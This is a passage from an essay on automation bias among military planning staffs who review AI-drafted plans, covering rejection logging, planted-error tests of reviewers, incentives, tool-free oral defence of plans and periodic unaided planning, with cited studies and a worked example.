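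Nobody appears to have tested whether logging makes a planning staff review better. Logging takes a few minutes per decision, and it is a form of surveillance because superiors could later use the records to assess officers' careers. Officers who know headquarters counts rejections may reject a few harmless details to look diligent.

The count is also hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues cite figures on RisCanvi, which Catalan officials use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials disagreed with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although just 18 per cent of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. The officials may have been rubber-stamping its assessments, but these figures don't show how many mistakes they let through, because the first covers all the assessments and the second only the high-risk ones.

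### Planting errors to measure detection

A low rejection rate can mean that the plans are good or that nobody is examining them. A headquarters can find out which by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch.

The organisers of an exercise might test a planning staff's review by planting errors, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. They might overstate a bridge's load limit in an estimate or delete the fuel requirement from an annex. Deletions matter because gaps can be hard to notice. In a set of object-detection experiments that Romeo and Conti review, people had more trouble spotting a target the AI had missed than recognising a false alarm.

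Suppose two headquarters each review 200 machine-drafted plans and reject four. Each also receives 20 further plans with one planted error.

| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary plans rejected | 4 of 200 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Planted errors caught | 16 of 20 (80%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Estimated bad plans among the 200 | 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 | 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 |
| Estimated bad plans approved | 1 | 36 |

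The logs are identical, but headquarters A has a good tool and alert reviewers, while headquarters B has probably approved dozens of bad plans. The estimate assumes that all the rejected plans really were bad and that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If planted errors are easier to spot, the true number of bad plans is higher. Twenty planted errors also give only a rough estimate, since catching two is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. Even at 32 per cent, headquarters B would have received about 12 bad plans and approved eight of them.

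An airport screener sees thousands of bags, but a headquarters writes few whole plans, so it would have to plant errors in smaller products such as estimates and annexes. The most serious danger is that a planted error ends up in a real order. Planting errors only in exercises avoids this, though officers may be more alert then than in their daily work. Reviewers may also learn to look for the kinds of errors the organisers usually plant and neglect others.

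Rewarding reviewers for catching flawed plans could help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that changing people's incentives significantly reduced their over-reliance on AI advice. A commander who offers such rewards also has to count the sound plans that reviewers wrongly reject, or an officer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

### Defending the plan without the tool

At the COA approval briefing, the commander can have the responsible officer explain the plan and answer questions with the tool switched off. An officer who expects this has a reason to understand the plan beforehand.

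Nobody seems to have tested an oral defence on a staff, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. In the personnel study by Kupfer and colleagues, stressing that participants were responsible for the decision had no significant effect on how much they checked. Romeo and Conti, who also cite an earlier review, conclude that accountability alone does not reduce automation bias. An oral defence might still work better than a reminder of responsibility, because staff must know the plan to answer a commander's questions.

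The commander could question section heads to check that they understand the plan, but how well this works would depend on the questions. An officer can memorise the tool's reasons for using the main bridge. It is harder to prepare for a changed condition, such as "The second bridge is gone and you have half the fuel. What do you do?" Questioning five section heads for 20 minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes of the commander's time, which is a lot when the whole staff has 16 hours. The method also favours good speakers, who may defend a bad plan more convincingly than a shy engineer defends a good one.

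### Planning without AI to keep the skill

Professional experience is the most consistent protection against automation bias in Romeo and Conti's review, but it is far from complete, and most of the evidence for it is medical. In the mammogram study, wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82 to 46 per cent, and that of inexperienced radiologists from 80 to 20 per cent.

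If officers gain and keep that experience by planning, a staff that only reviews machine drafts will gradually lose it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that people regularly do the task without AI. For a headquarters, this would mean doing mission analysis and COA development by hand in some exercises. Such practice would not help an officer who is tired at the end of a shift. For fatigue, they recommend breaks and rotation between tasks.

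Switching off the tool may not remove its influence. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with a biased AI's help kept making the same error as the AI when they worked alone. A staff that has used one tool for a year might likewise overlook the things the tool omits. The plan they write without the tool should therefore be assessed by an instructor who has not used it.

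This measure probably takes the most staff time. The 14 students at the staff college spent roughly 70 person-hours doing a mission analysis by hand, so four such exercises a year would take about 280. Nobody has established how often a staff needs to practise. An army could find out by having some headquarters plan unaided every quarter and others once a year, then testing them all on the same set of planted errors.
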